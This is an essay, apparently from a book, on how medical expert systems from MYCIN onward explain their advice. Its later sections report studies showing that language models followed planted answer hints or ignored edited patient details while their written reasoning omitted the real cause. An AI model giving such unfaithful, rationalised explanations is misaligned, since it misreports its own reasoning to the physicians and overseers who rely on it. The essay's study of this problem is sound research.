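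The prototype used its causal links both to reason and to explain. Its builders scored every concept for complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. When explaining a chain of links, the program always mentioned the concepts at both ends. It also mentioned any concept whose complexity lay between the user's expertise and two points above it, and any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise. Each request for more detail raised the upper limit on complexity by two points.

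Wallis and Shortliffe illustrate this with a chain from hyperparathyroidism (overactive parathyroid glands) to kidney stones. The table shows which concepts the program would mention at different levels of expertise.

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Level 3 | Level 3, more detail | Level 6 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical signal inside cells) | 9 | 1 | No | No | No | No |
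| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High urinary calcium | 7 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For a user at level 3, the acceptable range of complexity is 3 to 5, and the program explains only that hyperparathyroidism raises the calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the range extends to 7 and the explanation adds bone breakdown and urinary calcium. For a user at level 6, the range is 6 to 8. High blood calcium is too simple for this range, but the program still includes it because its importance, 8, is two points above the user's level.

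Wallis and Shortliffe print sessions for the first three settings. The last column applies the same rules to a user at the top of the expertise scale. No concept in the chain is complex or important enough to qualify, so an expert who asks how hyperparathyroidism causes kidney stones is told only that it does. Asking for more detail raises the upper limit but leaves the lower one at 10, so the expert could get an explanation only by giving a lower expertise rating.

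The design assumes that experts do not want to read what they already know. This is reasonable for routine advice, but an expert who suspects a mistake may want to check even the simple steps. Physicians also know some parts of medicine better than others, which a single rating cannot show. The builders suggested keeping a separate rating for each subject and updating it during a session, but they left this for later work.

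The scores had a similar problem. Biochemical detail is complex in both hormone disorders and glycogen storage diseases (inherited disorders in how the body stores sugar), but it is important only for understanding the storage diseases. A concept's fixed importance score could therefore easily be wrong for some questions. Scoring every concept by hand would also be a lot of work in a program the size of MYCIN.

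Even the detailed answers can sound more certain than the program's knowledge. In the kidney-stone chain, the link from bone breakdown to high blood calcium has a certainty factor of 0.6, and the link from urinary calcium to calcium-based stones has 0.5. Multiplying these factors, as MYCIN does, would reduce a starting certainty of 1 to 0.3 over those two links alone, but the printed explanations describe each step only as a cause of the next. Parathyroid hormone also makes the kidneys retain calcium, which lowers the amount in the urine. Wallis and Shortliffe acknowledge this opposing effect, but the chain leaves it out.

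### Uncertain and unknown causes

Physicians usually reason from effects back to causes, and the prototype could explain some of the uncertainty in its own reasoning of this kind. In one example, the program takes raised bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus as evidence of haemolysis, the destruction of the fetus's red blood cells. Bilirubin is a pigment that forms when red cells break down. When the user asks why, the program explains how bilirubin passes from the fetus's blood into the fluid. It adds that reasoning back from bilirubin to haemolysis is less certain, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier test.

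This helps a physician with doubts, because it gives circumstances in which the inference would fail. The physician can check whether the mother has had an injury or a previous test. MYCIN would have displayed a certainty factor below 1 without giving possible reasons for the uncertainty.

Knowing the causes does not supply the number, however. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a cause given an effect is

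P(cause | effect) = P(effect | cause) × P(cause) / P(effect).

Suppose that 10 of every 100 fetuses tested have haemolysis, all 10 have raised bilirubin, and another 5 have raised bilirubin for other reasons. The probability of haemolysis given raised bilirubin is then (1 × 0.10) / 0.15, or about 67%. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that real figures are rarely available and vary between places and groups of patients, so they took the strength of such rules from experts, as MYCIN's builders had done.

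When a mechanism was known but the prototype's builders did not want to break it into steps, they attached a short paragraph to the rule, such as the description of bilirubin passing into the fluid. Like any stored text, such a paragraph could come to disagree with the rule. When medicine had established only that two things tend to occur together, the program would report that no cause was known and describe the strength of the association. This gives a physician less to reason with than a causal chain, but it avoids implying a cause that has not been established.

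Wallis and Shortliffe describe their program as a prototype. It required questions in a fixed format, and they report no trial with clinicians.

### Commenting on the physician's own plan

A physician often has a plan before consulting a program, and may only want to know whether anything is wrong with it. A critiquing program takes the physician's plan as part of its input and comments on it. Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, a dissertation proposal about a program for treating severe injuries, gives an example in which a physician does the critiquing. A junior surgeon treating a gunshot wound to the abdomen orders a CT scan before operating. The supervising physician points out that an X-ray would provide the same information faster, and also suggests a chest X-ray in case the bullet travelled upwards. Both comments give the surgeon a reason to change the plan without explaining the underlying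 physiology.

Perry Miller designed ATTENDING, the first program to be known as a critiquing system, to review plans for anaesthesia. Patients and physicians vary, and there is often more than one good way to anaesthetise someone. A program that presents a single answer may annoy a physician who prefers an equally good alternative, or lead another to accept its answer without thinking.

ATTENDING represented the possible plans as a network of decisions, with smaller choices nested inside larger ones. Links in the network led to descriptions of how particular medical problems affect anaesthesia. The program followed the physician's choices through the network, assessed their risks for the patient, and looked for better alternatives. It then wrote a critique in ordinary prose that discussed the risks and approved the decisions it found acceptable. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) describes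 identifying and discussing risks and trade-offs as central to the method.

The causal explanations lacked comparisons of this kind. XPLAIN, for example, explained why digitalis was more dangerous for a patient with low potassium, but it did not compare that danger with the risk of giving too little of the drug. A physician choosing between two treatments needs that comparison as well as the medical facts.

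ONCOCIN, Stanford's program for planning chemotherapy, shows that a program's reasons may change little when it starts to critique physicians' plans. According to Gertner, its builders turned to critiquing because physicians disliked having to justify each departure from the program's recommendation. The new version still worked out its own treatment plan but did not show it until the physician had entered one. Its hierarchical plan analyser arranged the physician's plan into levels and compared it with the program's plan step by step. ONCOCIN then listed the significant differences and prompted the physician to choose which ones it should explain.

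The program explained its recommendation by translating the rule behind it into English. It listed the facts supporting that rule as further topics, and the physician could select a fact to see where it had come from. This is still a rule trace. The program compared its plan with the physician's to find where they disagreed, but a physician who disagreed because the rule seemed wrong would only see the rule again. Gertner also found the process awkward and slow, and thought it would not suit an emergency.

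Critiquing can work without a causal model. Miller later built critiquing programs for several other areas of medicine and concluded that they need different depths of knowledge. ONCOCIN had written cancer protocols, so it needed only to detect departures from them. No standard protocol existed for managing patients on ventilators, so Miller's program for that task worked out the goals of treatment and checked whether the physician's plan met them. Other problems require reasoning from basic principles. A comment based on a protocol or a goal can be useful even if nobody knows the mechanism, but it gives a physician less help in deciding when a patient should be an exception.

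Clinicians had more contact with critiquing programs than with the causal prototypes. Miller reports that ATTENDING was being used experimentally to teach anaesthesia residents. *ATTENDING*, another paper on the program, suggests, as a prediction rather than a finding, that critiquing may be more acceptable to clinicians and avoid some legal problems. ONCOCIN was already in a clinic, but *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a paper by its builders, describes the critiquing version as current research.

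Gertner reports more formal evaluations of two later programs. Johan van der Lei's Hypercritic used computerised medical records to review the treatment of high blood pressure, and van der Lei compared its comments with those of eight physicians. Hypercritic made fewer comments than the physicians and missed several kinds of problem, but its comments agreed well with their opinions. TraumAID, which Gertner was extending, produced complete plans for treating injuries. Expert judges found its plans unacceptable in 4 of 97 cases, compared with 14 for the care patients had actually received. Both evaluations tested the programs' medical judgement, but not whether physicians who received comments found the reasons for them convincing.

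## Explanations that satisfy the reader but misreport the reasoning

Even if physicians had found a critiquing program's comments convincing, the reasons given might have been unsound, or the program might not have used them. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the program's output. It is medically true if it is right about the drugs, diseases and patients involved. It is satisfying if the reader feels it has answered the question. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two.

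MYCIN's reply about J. Smith's steroids cited Rule 395 and question 23, and it accurately reported the program's reasoning. It would satisfy few physicians, because the user had to ask again to learn what question 23 was, and the rule behind the reply is false for some patients.

Suppose a physician asks why MYCIN will not prescribe tetracycline for a six-year-old, and a program replies that the drug bonds with calcium ions. The reply is true but not faithful to MYCIN's reasoning, because MYCIN's rule contains only an age and a prohibition. It also will not satisfy a physician who wants to know what harm the drug does.

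The students' discredited explanation that "bacteria eat glucose" is satisfying but untrue. According to Clancey, it appeals to students because glucose is a food and they picture bacteria as small versions of larger creatures that eat. A program that printed this explanation beside a conclusion would also misreport its reasoning, unless it had actually reasoned about what bacteria eat.

True explanations can appeal in the same way. When physicians say that steroids lower a patient's defences, they draw on a familiar picture of infection as a war, and steroids do weaken the immune system. An explanation's appeal is therefore a poor guide to its truth. A physician can check whether an explanation is medically true by consulting medical references, but checking whether it is faithful to the program's reasoning requires access to the program's workings or experiments on it.

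### Prewritten text

The simplest way to make a program explain itself is to write the explanations in advance. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, cite Bleich's 1972 program for disorders of the body's salts and acidity as an early example. A programmer attaches an English passage to each part of the code, and the computer displays the passage when it reaches that part. An expert can write the passages, so they can be as true and satisfying as the expert can make them.

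Prewritten explanations can also start out faithful, but editing the code does not update the text, as with Yu's paragraph on burns. Suppose a programmer had given the Digitalis Therapy Advisor the message "I am reducing the dose by a quarter because high calcium makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis", and a colleague later changed the reduction to a third but forgot to update the message. The program would then reduce the dose by a third while reporting a reduction of a quarter.

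The program would still work because, as Swartout observes, the computer handles one piece of stored text much like another. A physician who worked out the dose by hand might catch the wrong fraction. But if the colleague had changed only the medical reason for the reduction, checking the dose would not have revealed the change.

Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, put fidelity first in their list of requirements. They wanted a program to compose its explanations directly from the knowledge it uses to solve problems. XPLAIN derived its code and its reasons from the same facts for the same purpose. Moore and Paris ruled out fixed templates as well as whole prewritten passages. MYCIN used templates, which could mislead even when nobody had changed the program. Since any certainty above 0.2 could satisfy a condition, a display could state that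 an organism was a coccus when MYCIN's certainty was only 0.3.

### Rebuilding the argument for the user

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) deliberately gave up strict fidelity to the program's reasoning. They thought a trace of detailed problem-solving steps suited the engineers who maintained a program much better than the people who used it. In their approach, called reconstructive explanation, one program solves the problem and another builds an argument for the answer, so the "line of explanation" can differ from the "line of reasoning".

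Their prototype was called REX. According to Lacave and Díez, the expert system passed on clues about its reasoning, and a filter chose which to use. The explanation program then searched its own store of knowledge for an argument connecting those clues, and another component put the argument into English. REX could also follow the expert system's original trace more or less closely, depending on the audience.

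In the 1978 session, MYCIN gave seven rule numbers as its grounds for bacterial meningitis. A reconstructive program could instead present the argument a textbook would give from the main findings to that diagnosis. Most physicians would probably prefer the textbook argument.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, defends the method by comparing it to what human experts do. Experts remember only part of how they solved a problem. When asked to explain it, they fill the gaps with related knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks, and Wick suggests that this freedom is partly why human explanations are good. People also sometimes spot a mistake while explaining their work, and a program that rebuilt its argument might likewise find exceptions to its own rules.

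This comparison is also an argument against the method, because an expert who fills gaps from a textbook may sincerely report reasons that played no part in the decision. Filling gaps this way may make human explanations both satisfying to hear and unreliable as reports of the reasoning.

Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, ask whether such explanations deceive the user. Their tool, RIETO, explained plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe and did not use the planning program's trace. They concede that developers need a trace to check that the program works as intended. But they argue that users mainly want to know whether the plan is good, and that a separate argument can help them judge this. The planning program may have to leave out some relevant knowledge to finish a plan, whereas RIETO can apply everything in the knowledge base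 to the one detail the user has questioned.

RIETO could also show that its rules conflicted with a plan. If a user asked why a cut had a certain speed, RIETO searched for rules about cutting speed that applied to the job and supported that speed. If it found rules that applied but none that supported the speed, it reported that it could not justify the speed and listed the rules that supported a different one. A trace cannot do this because it only repeats the rules that the program followed.

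But RIETO could answer "why?" with a single supporting rule, even if other rules opposed the solution. Kühn and Birk acknowledge that this step introduces "a bias in favor of the given solution". The user could see the opposing rules only by suggesting another value and asking "why not?", or by asking for everything relevant. RIETO also used the same knowledge base as the planning program, so a false rule could cause errors in both. Kühn and Birk report no trial with users.

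A reconstructed argument could also hide a mistake about the patient. A physician could use MYCIN's trace to find a wrongly entered Gram stain, but a reconstructed argument might leave out the stain and justify the recommended drug on other grounds. The drug may well be right on those grounds, but the error would stay in the record and could affect the next decision. The physician would also be wrong about why the program had chosen the drug, unless the display labeled the argument as separate from the program's reasoning. With that label, the argument would be a second opinion, though not a fully independent one.

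According to Wick, participants at workshops in 1988 and 1990 argued heatedly over whether explanation should be a task in its own right. By 1993, most participants in a similar workshop agreed that it should, but Wick thought serious questions remained open.

### Clancey's second thoughts about justification

By then Clancey had come to doubt whether the reasons behind MYCIN's rules could show that the rules were correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in 1975 on why the tetracycline rule was so hard to understand. At the time he labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

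The group originally saw support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. Clancey now preferred to call it a design rationale, an account of why people built the rule as they did. He argued that people can produce any number of rationales for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances in which they use it. A useful rationale would describe how the previous version had failed in practice, and would not be treated as proof that the new version was true.

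In the doxycycline case, a justification of the old kind would be that tetracyclines bind to calcium and stain growing teeth. A design rationale for the revised rule would also explain that the exception was added because the old rule had led physicians to withhold doxycycline from children with Rocky Mountain spotted fever. Anyone who later considered removing the exception would then know that physicians might again withhold the drug.

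Neither text would show that the exception is safe. The evidence for that comes from the researchers who examined children's teeth, and it counts against one rationale and in favour of another. People can always write more rationales, but that doesn't make them all equally good. Clancey's view works better as a warning against mistaking a well-written reason for evidence. As a better test, he says that if he were starting again, he would have medical students look for new cases that defeated MYCIN and explain why it had failed.

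### What language models write

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce new text a small piece at a time. When asked a medical question, they can write out several steps of reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps often read like a good consultant's explanation.

MYCIN displayed the rule that it had run. A language model's written steps are not a trace in that sense. The model calculates each piece of text from everything before it, using billions of numbers set during training, and the steps are part of the output rather than a record of the calculation. The calculation may already make one answer more likely before the first step appears, and the steps may not mention what made it more likely.

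Unlike prewritten text, the steps in a model's chain of thought can change its answer, because the model calculates the answer from text that includes them. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do. Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would not by itself justify the answer, since it could accurately show that the model relied on a false claim about a drug.

### Planted hints

In one kind of experiment, researchers give the model a hint and check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (March 2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added lines such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", some of which named a wrong option.

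| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option named in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The hints clearly changed most of the answers, yet two of the models almost never mentioned them. A physician reading those models' reasoning would have seen medical grounds for a wrong answer and no sign that it came from a hint. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but it followed wrong hints about as often as the others. By contrast, when a physician told MYCIN that they suspected *E. coli*, the program listed that suspicion among its evidence.

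The hint in this test stated outright which answer was correct, and developers train these models to take account of what users tell them, so subtler suggestions might have less effect. Afolabi and colleagues also counted mentions by searching for set phrases, which could miss some that were worded differently.

A reply to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) raises a deeper objection, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to build a medical case for option B, and that case might then produce the answer. The written steps would be real, but they would leave out why the model started on option B, which a physician would want to know if the hint was a colleague's mistaken guess.

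Afolabi and colleagues also tried a less direct cue, which rarely swayed the models. They showed each model three example questions whose correct answer was always B, then a question whose correct answer was something else. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues contrast this with work from 2023, in which such patterns had swayed models.

### Changing the patient

A chain of thought that follows the case should change when details of the case change. Xu, Gao and colleagues tested this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (August 2026), using the written reasoning of 11 freely downloadable models on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions. They changed the patient's age or sex, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or swapped words such as "mild" and "severe".

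One edited question replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness". Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute illness and answered with the same drug as before. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning likewise did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. The reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually not a mistake. A model might also consider a detail but leave it out of its written reasoning because it doesn't affect the answer. Xu and colleagues had another language model judge the reasoning by its meaning instead of its exact words, and the result was nearly the same, at 74.3%. This method also cannot detect a detail that the model used but did not mention.

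The percentages imply that in about 17% of cases, the answer changed although the reasoning never mentioned the new detail. These cases are harder to excuse because a reader could not have learned what in the edited question had altered the answer. The clinicians looked at 75 changed answers and agreed that 10 were harmful. In one, changing the patient's age or sex turned an apparent case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, into a non-urgent one.

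Neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 51% of cases for a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason at length, and in 68% to 96% of cases for most of the other models. Nearly all 11 models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026, so these figures may not apply to the models physicians are likely to use now.

### Whether the answer depends on the text

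Researchers have also altered the reasoning or the evidence it cites. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to support every step with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps, which they took as a sign that models often make up their reasons after reaching an answer.

That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a physician who used all of them would often reach the same answer with one missing. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, but they compare rates in two groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell by about 2 points when steps were removed. The published figures imply that removing a step made roughly 5% of its 92 correct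 answers wrong and corrected roughly 33% of its 8 wrong ones, or about five new errors for every three corrections. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in this field, and notes that the study was small and used only multiple-choice questions.

Xu and colleagues edited the models' reasoning by cutting it short, deleting a step or changing a key word. They then removed the final answer and let the model continue. Accuracy hardly changed, with 11 of 14 models staying within 1.6 points. But the models could still see the question, so they could have solved it again from scratch. The test shows that they did not need those particular steps, but it does not show that they ignore their reasoning when it is left unedited.

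Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They note that this is a weaker claim than unfaithfulness, and that decorative reasoning could still help a reader check an answer. Some of their results suggest that the text was not purely decorative. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points lower when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.7 points lower. Unless the change of instructions caused the drop, writing out the reasoning must have made the answers worse.

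*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) found the same effect in another medical model, whose accuracy fell by 5.7 points from 47.6%. In one example, the model correctly chose candidiasis, a yeast infection, when it answered directly. When it wrote out its reasoning, it described tuberculosis as "rare in children" but chose it anyway.

The most favourable result comes from *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a July study of two models that read medical images and text. When researchers inserted a claim into a model's own reasoning, it carried through to the answer in 73.5% of cases for one model and 61.6% for the other. The study concludes that the reasoning a reader sees is what produced the answer. The models used the claim less when the researchers put it in a new prompt instead, by 39.8 points in one model and 4.9 in the other, so the result depends heavily on how a study inserts its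 text.

The content of the inserted text also matters. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models tend to copy an answer stated in the reasoning, even when their own correct working leads to a different one. If an inserted claim names a diagnosis, the model may just repeat it. This tendency could also make Xu and colleagues' edits look harmless, since a model could ignore a corrupted step if the right option was still named nearby. These experiments show that written reasoning can influence a model's answer, but they do not give a physician a way to tell whether it did so for a particular patient.

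Reading the explanation more carefully would not show whether it matches the reasoning behind the answer. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The laypeople rated all three models about equally well, while the physicians saw clear differences and preferred ChatGPT-5. The laypeople tended to find ChatGPT-5's answers harder to understand when the physicians judged them more accurate and complete. Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings as a measure of faithfulness, but the physicians were judging qualities such as accuracy, consistency and potential harm. They could recognise a bad answer but could not see how the model had produced it.

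## The kinds of reasons physicians need

Physicians can deal with an obviously bad answer more easily than with advice that looks reasonable but differs from what they would have done. To decide whether to follow such advice, they need reasons, and a list of rules is only one thing a program could offer.

### What physicians asked for in 1980

MYCIN's builders had relied on their own intuitions about what physicians wanted. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) report a survey of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were the 41% who replied from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated community physicians. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table shows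 nine of the statements.

| A consultation program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| respond to voice commands and not require typing | 0.26 |
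| never make an error in treatment planning | -0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | -0.80 |

Explanation ranked first among the 15 statements, but this does not show that physicians cared more about explanations than about accuracy. Explaining advice is an ordinary ability, whereas the statement that a program should "never make an incorrect diagnosis" required perfection, which no human consultant achieves. A physician could reject that statement and still want a very accurate program. None of the 15 statements addressed whether a program should be as accurate as a specialist.

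The sample was also narrow. Everyone in it either had ties to Stanford or had signed up for a course on the subject, and 88 of the 149 people in the random sample never replied. Teach and Shortliffe concede in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole country, but they write in their recommendations that a national survey would probably find much the same. The ratings of these demands hardly varied with specialty, type of practice or experience with computers, which counts in their favour.

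The course, taught by 15 physicians and computer scientists who worked on consultation programs, changed participants' answers. Among the half who filled in the questionnaire again afterwards, the average demand rose from 0.44 to 0.72. Physicians' demands of a program seem to depend partly on what others have told them programs might do.

The survey also recorded what physicians said they wanted, not how they behaved. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians will reject a program that gives dogmatic advice, even if the advice is accurate, but the survey did not give anyone a program to accept or reject. Its respondents ranked ease of use ninth, whereas MYCIN's builders had expected typing and waiting to keep physicians away, and users of ONCOCIN complained about extra questions. In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey list seven steps for evaluating a program, which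 include showing separately that physicians return to it when they have a choice, that it changes how they treat patients, and that the patients benefit. They knew of no medical program that had passed all seven.

### What users asked in front of the program

The survey also left open what physicians meant by "explain". A physician who strongly agreed might have wanted the program's calculations, the underlying physiology or a journal reference. Swartout's informal sessions in 1979 are more helpful here, because the medical students and fellows asked questions while using the Digitalis Therapy Advisor.

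One user asked how the program had calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the body, and added, "That's a little lower than I anticipated." Swartout classed this as a question about method, but the remark suggests that the user already had a figure in mind and wanted to know whether that figure or the program's was wrong. A list of calculations would help with that only if it showed where the program's reasoning differed from the user's.

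Another user was confused when the program asked whether the patient's renal function was stable. The patient's kidneys were working badly, but no worse than before. Swartout confirmed that this counted as stable, but left such confusions out of the work on XPLAIN. They still matter, because if the user had answered "no", the program would have planned a dose for a patient with unstable renal function, and even a flawless justification of that dose would not have exposed the mistake.

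### Six kinds of reason

The reasons a physician might want fall into six kinds. MYCIN's advice about *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* shows how they differ. In an exchange that Wallis and Shortliffe print, a user asks whether MYCIN treats this organism with carbenicillin when it is in the blood. MYCIN answers yes and gives three first choices, which each combine carbenicillin with one of tobramycin, gentamicin or amikacin. These three drugs are aminoglycosides, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. The second choices are the same three drugs without carbenicillin.

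| Kind of reason | What it tells the physician | For carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in this patient | Which facts about the patient led to the advice | The laboratory grew *Pseudomonas* from the patient's blood |
| Causal mechanism | How the disease or treatment produces its effects | The two drugs together kill the bacteria better than either does alone |
| Published evidence | What happened to patients in studies, or what guidelines conclude from them | Death rates among patients treated with two drugs and with one |
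| The system's record | How often its advice has been right for similar patients | Specialists' verdicts on MYCIN's earlier prescriptions for *Pseudomonas* |
| Rejected alternatives | What else was possible, and why it seemed worse | Why an aminoglycoside alone is only a second choice |
| Uncertainty and limits | How sure the system is, and when its advice no longer applies | The ranking assumes that the bacteria are sensitive to the drugs |

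MYCIN could supply some of these reasons. Its HOW command traced conclusions back to the findings. The reply about *Pseudomonas* includes the alternatives and the assumption about sensitivity, but leaves out the drugs' synergy, the extra effect they have together. MYCIN also had no track record for this organism. The closest thing was the early evaluation of its advice on bacteremia of all kinds.

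Each kind of reason protects against a different mistake. If the laboratory has mixed up two patients' samples, only the findings will help the physician notice. Knowing the mechanism helps with exceptions to a rule. Carbenicillin is a penicillin, and penicillins are usually thought to produce the synergy by damaging the bacterium's wall, which lets more of the aminoglycoside in. A physician whose patient is allergic to penicillin could infer that the best substitute is another drug that attacks the wall. Someone who knew only the rule might drop carbenicillin and give the second choice.

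Alternatives matter most when the preferred treatment carries a risk for the patient. If the patient's kidneys are failing, for example, MYCIN's list has no safer option, because all six entries contain an aminoglycoside, which can damage the kidneys. The physician would need to know how much worse a treatment without an aminoglycoside would be, and couldn't learn that from the findings or the mechanism.

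One kind of reason cannot replace another. Even when a mechanism is plausible, someone has to check it against what happens to patients, as with doxycycline and children's teeth. Synergy between two drugs is a better reason for prescribing both than the one MYCIN gave, but it does not show that patients who receive both are more likely to survive.

### Whether the synergy saved lives

Early evidence suggested that a combination of drugs worked better than one drug against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. In *Antibiotic Therapy for Pseudomonas aeruginosa Bacteremia* (1989), Hilf, Yu (the physician who wrote MYCIN's rule about burns) and colleagues followed 200 patients with this organism in their blood. Of those who received a combination, 27% died, compared with 47% of those who received one drug. But the patients' own physicians had chosen the treatments, so the two groups may have differed in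 other ways.

Randomised trials avoid that problem. Paul, Benuri-Silbiger and colleagues (2004), in *Beta Lactam Monotherapy versus Beta Lactam-Aminoglycoside Combination Therapy for Sepsis in Immunocompetent Patients*, pooled 64 trials with more than 7,500 patients. Adding an aminoglycoside to a beta-lactam, an antibiotic from the family that includes penicillins, did not reduce deaths and caused more kidney damage. The 426 patients with *Pseudomonas* showed no sign of a benefit either, though a modest one could go undetected in a group of that size.

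Guidance has moved the same way. In 2024 the Infectious Diseases Society of America did not suggest combination treatment for *Pseudomonas* strains that resist most standard drugs once tests had shown that one of its preferred beta-lactams worked against the patient's strain.

There is still a good reason to give two drugs before the test results arrive, because two drugs are more likely to include one that works. This reason is different from synergy, and it cannot explain MYCIN's ranking, which assumes that the organism is sensitive to the drugs.

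The trials show that the mechanism was weak evidence that a second drug would help patients. They do not prove that MYCIN was wrong in the 1970s, because most of them used newer beta-lactams that are more powerful than carbenicillin, which may have needed a second drug. If MYCIN's builders had added the synergy to the rule, physicians would have understood the advice better, but some might have kept giving a second drug that harmed kidneys without saving lives. A physician who could have only one of the six kinds of reason for this decision should have asked for the trials.

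### London's case for reliability

The philosopher Alex John London made a general argument of this sort in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), in reply to objections to medical AI systems whose workings nobody could explain. He argued that medicine already accepts treatments without knowing how they work, and that careful testing justifies their use. Physicians prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain.

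London also thought medicine's causal theories were too incomplete, and too often mistaken, to serve as a general standard. If an opaque system has proved more accurate than an interpretable one at a well-defined task, insisting on the interpretable one could lead to avoidable deaths. Hospitals should instead demand good evidence that the system is reliable and use it only for the tasks it has been tested on.

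The *Pseudomonas* trials are the kind of case London had in mind, since physicians trusted a plausible mechanism more than they should have. But an average success rate can also mislead physicians, because they treat individual patients.

Suppose a system advises on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have kidney disease. It is right for 95% of the 900 patients with healthy kidneys and 60% of those with kidney disease. Overall it is right for 855 + 60 = 915 patients, or 91.5%. A physician who knows only the overall figure will trust the system far too much when the next patient has kidney disease. If the system listed the findings it had used, and kidney function was not among them, the physician would have a reason to doubt that recommendation.

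London could answer that the system should be tested separately on patients with kidney disease. That works for large groups that someone has thought of in advance, but less well for a patient with three unusual conditions, because there may never be enough similar patients to produce a reliable figure.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a harder case. Researchers had trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, which consisted of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the hospital records because patients with asthma went straight to intensive care, where treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment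 that had lowered their risk. The researchers chose not to use the most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same rule and nobody could have found it by reading the model.

Checking the predictions against more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because the predictions were correct. London could fairly reply that the hospitals needed a trial of the decision to send patients home, not a test of how well deaths were predicted. But such a trial would have put patients with asthma at risk to find a danger that a physician could see by reading one line.

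Other critics are concerned with responsibility. In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) consider a physician who disagrees with an opaque system. The system may be more accurate in general, but the physician cannot tell whether it is right this time. Grote and Berens argue that this situation could undermine the physician's authority and make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

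A physician can responsibly prescribe a drug without knowing its mechanism, as with lithium. But a physician who prescribes lithium can consult published trials, known side effects and contraindications. A bare recommendation from a computer comes with none of these. London's argument is a convincing reason to stop treating knowledge of the mechanism as essential. It makes the system's record and limits more important, and the asthma case suggests that physicians should still be able to see which findings affected the system's output and in which direction.

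### What clinicians ask for now

Recent interviews largely fit this picture. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Most of them wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the patients whose data had gone into the model. One clinician wondered whether a model would suit a patient with N2 cancer, a stage defined by spread to the lymph nodes, if all the patients in its data were at stage N1. Others asked how many patients were in the data, where they came from and whom the developers had left out.

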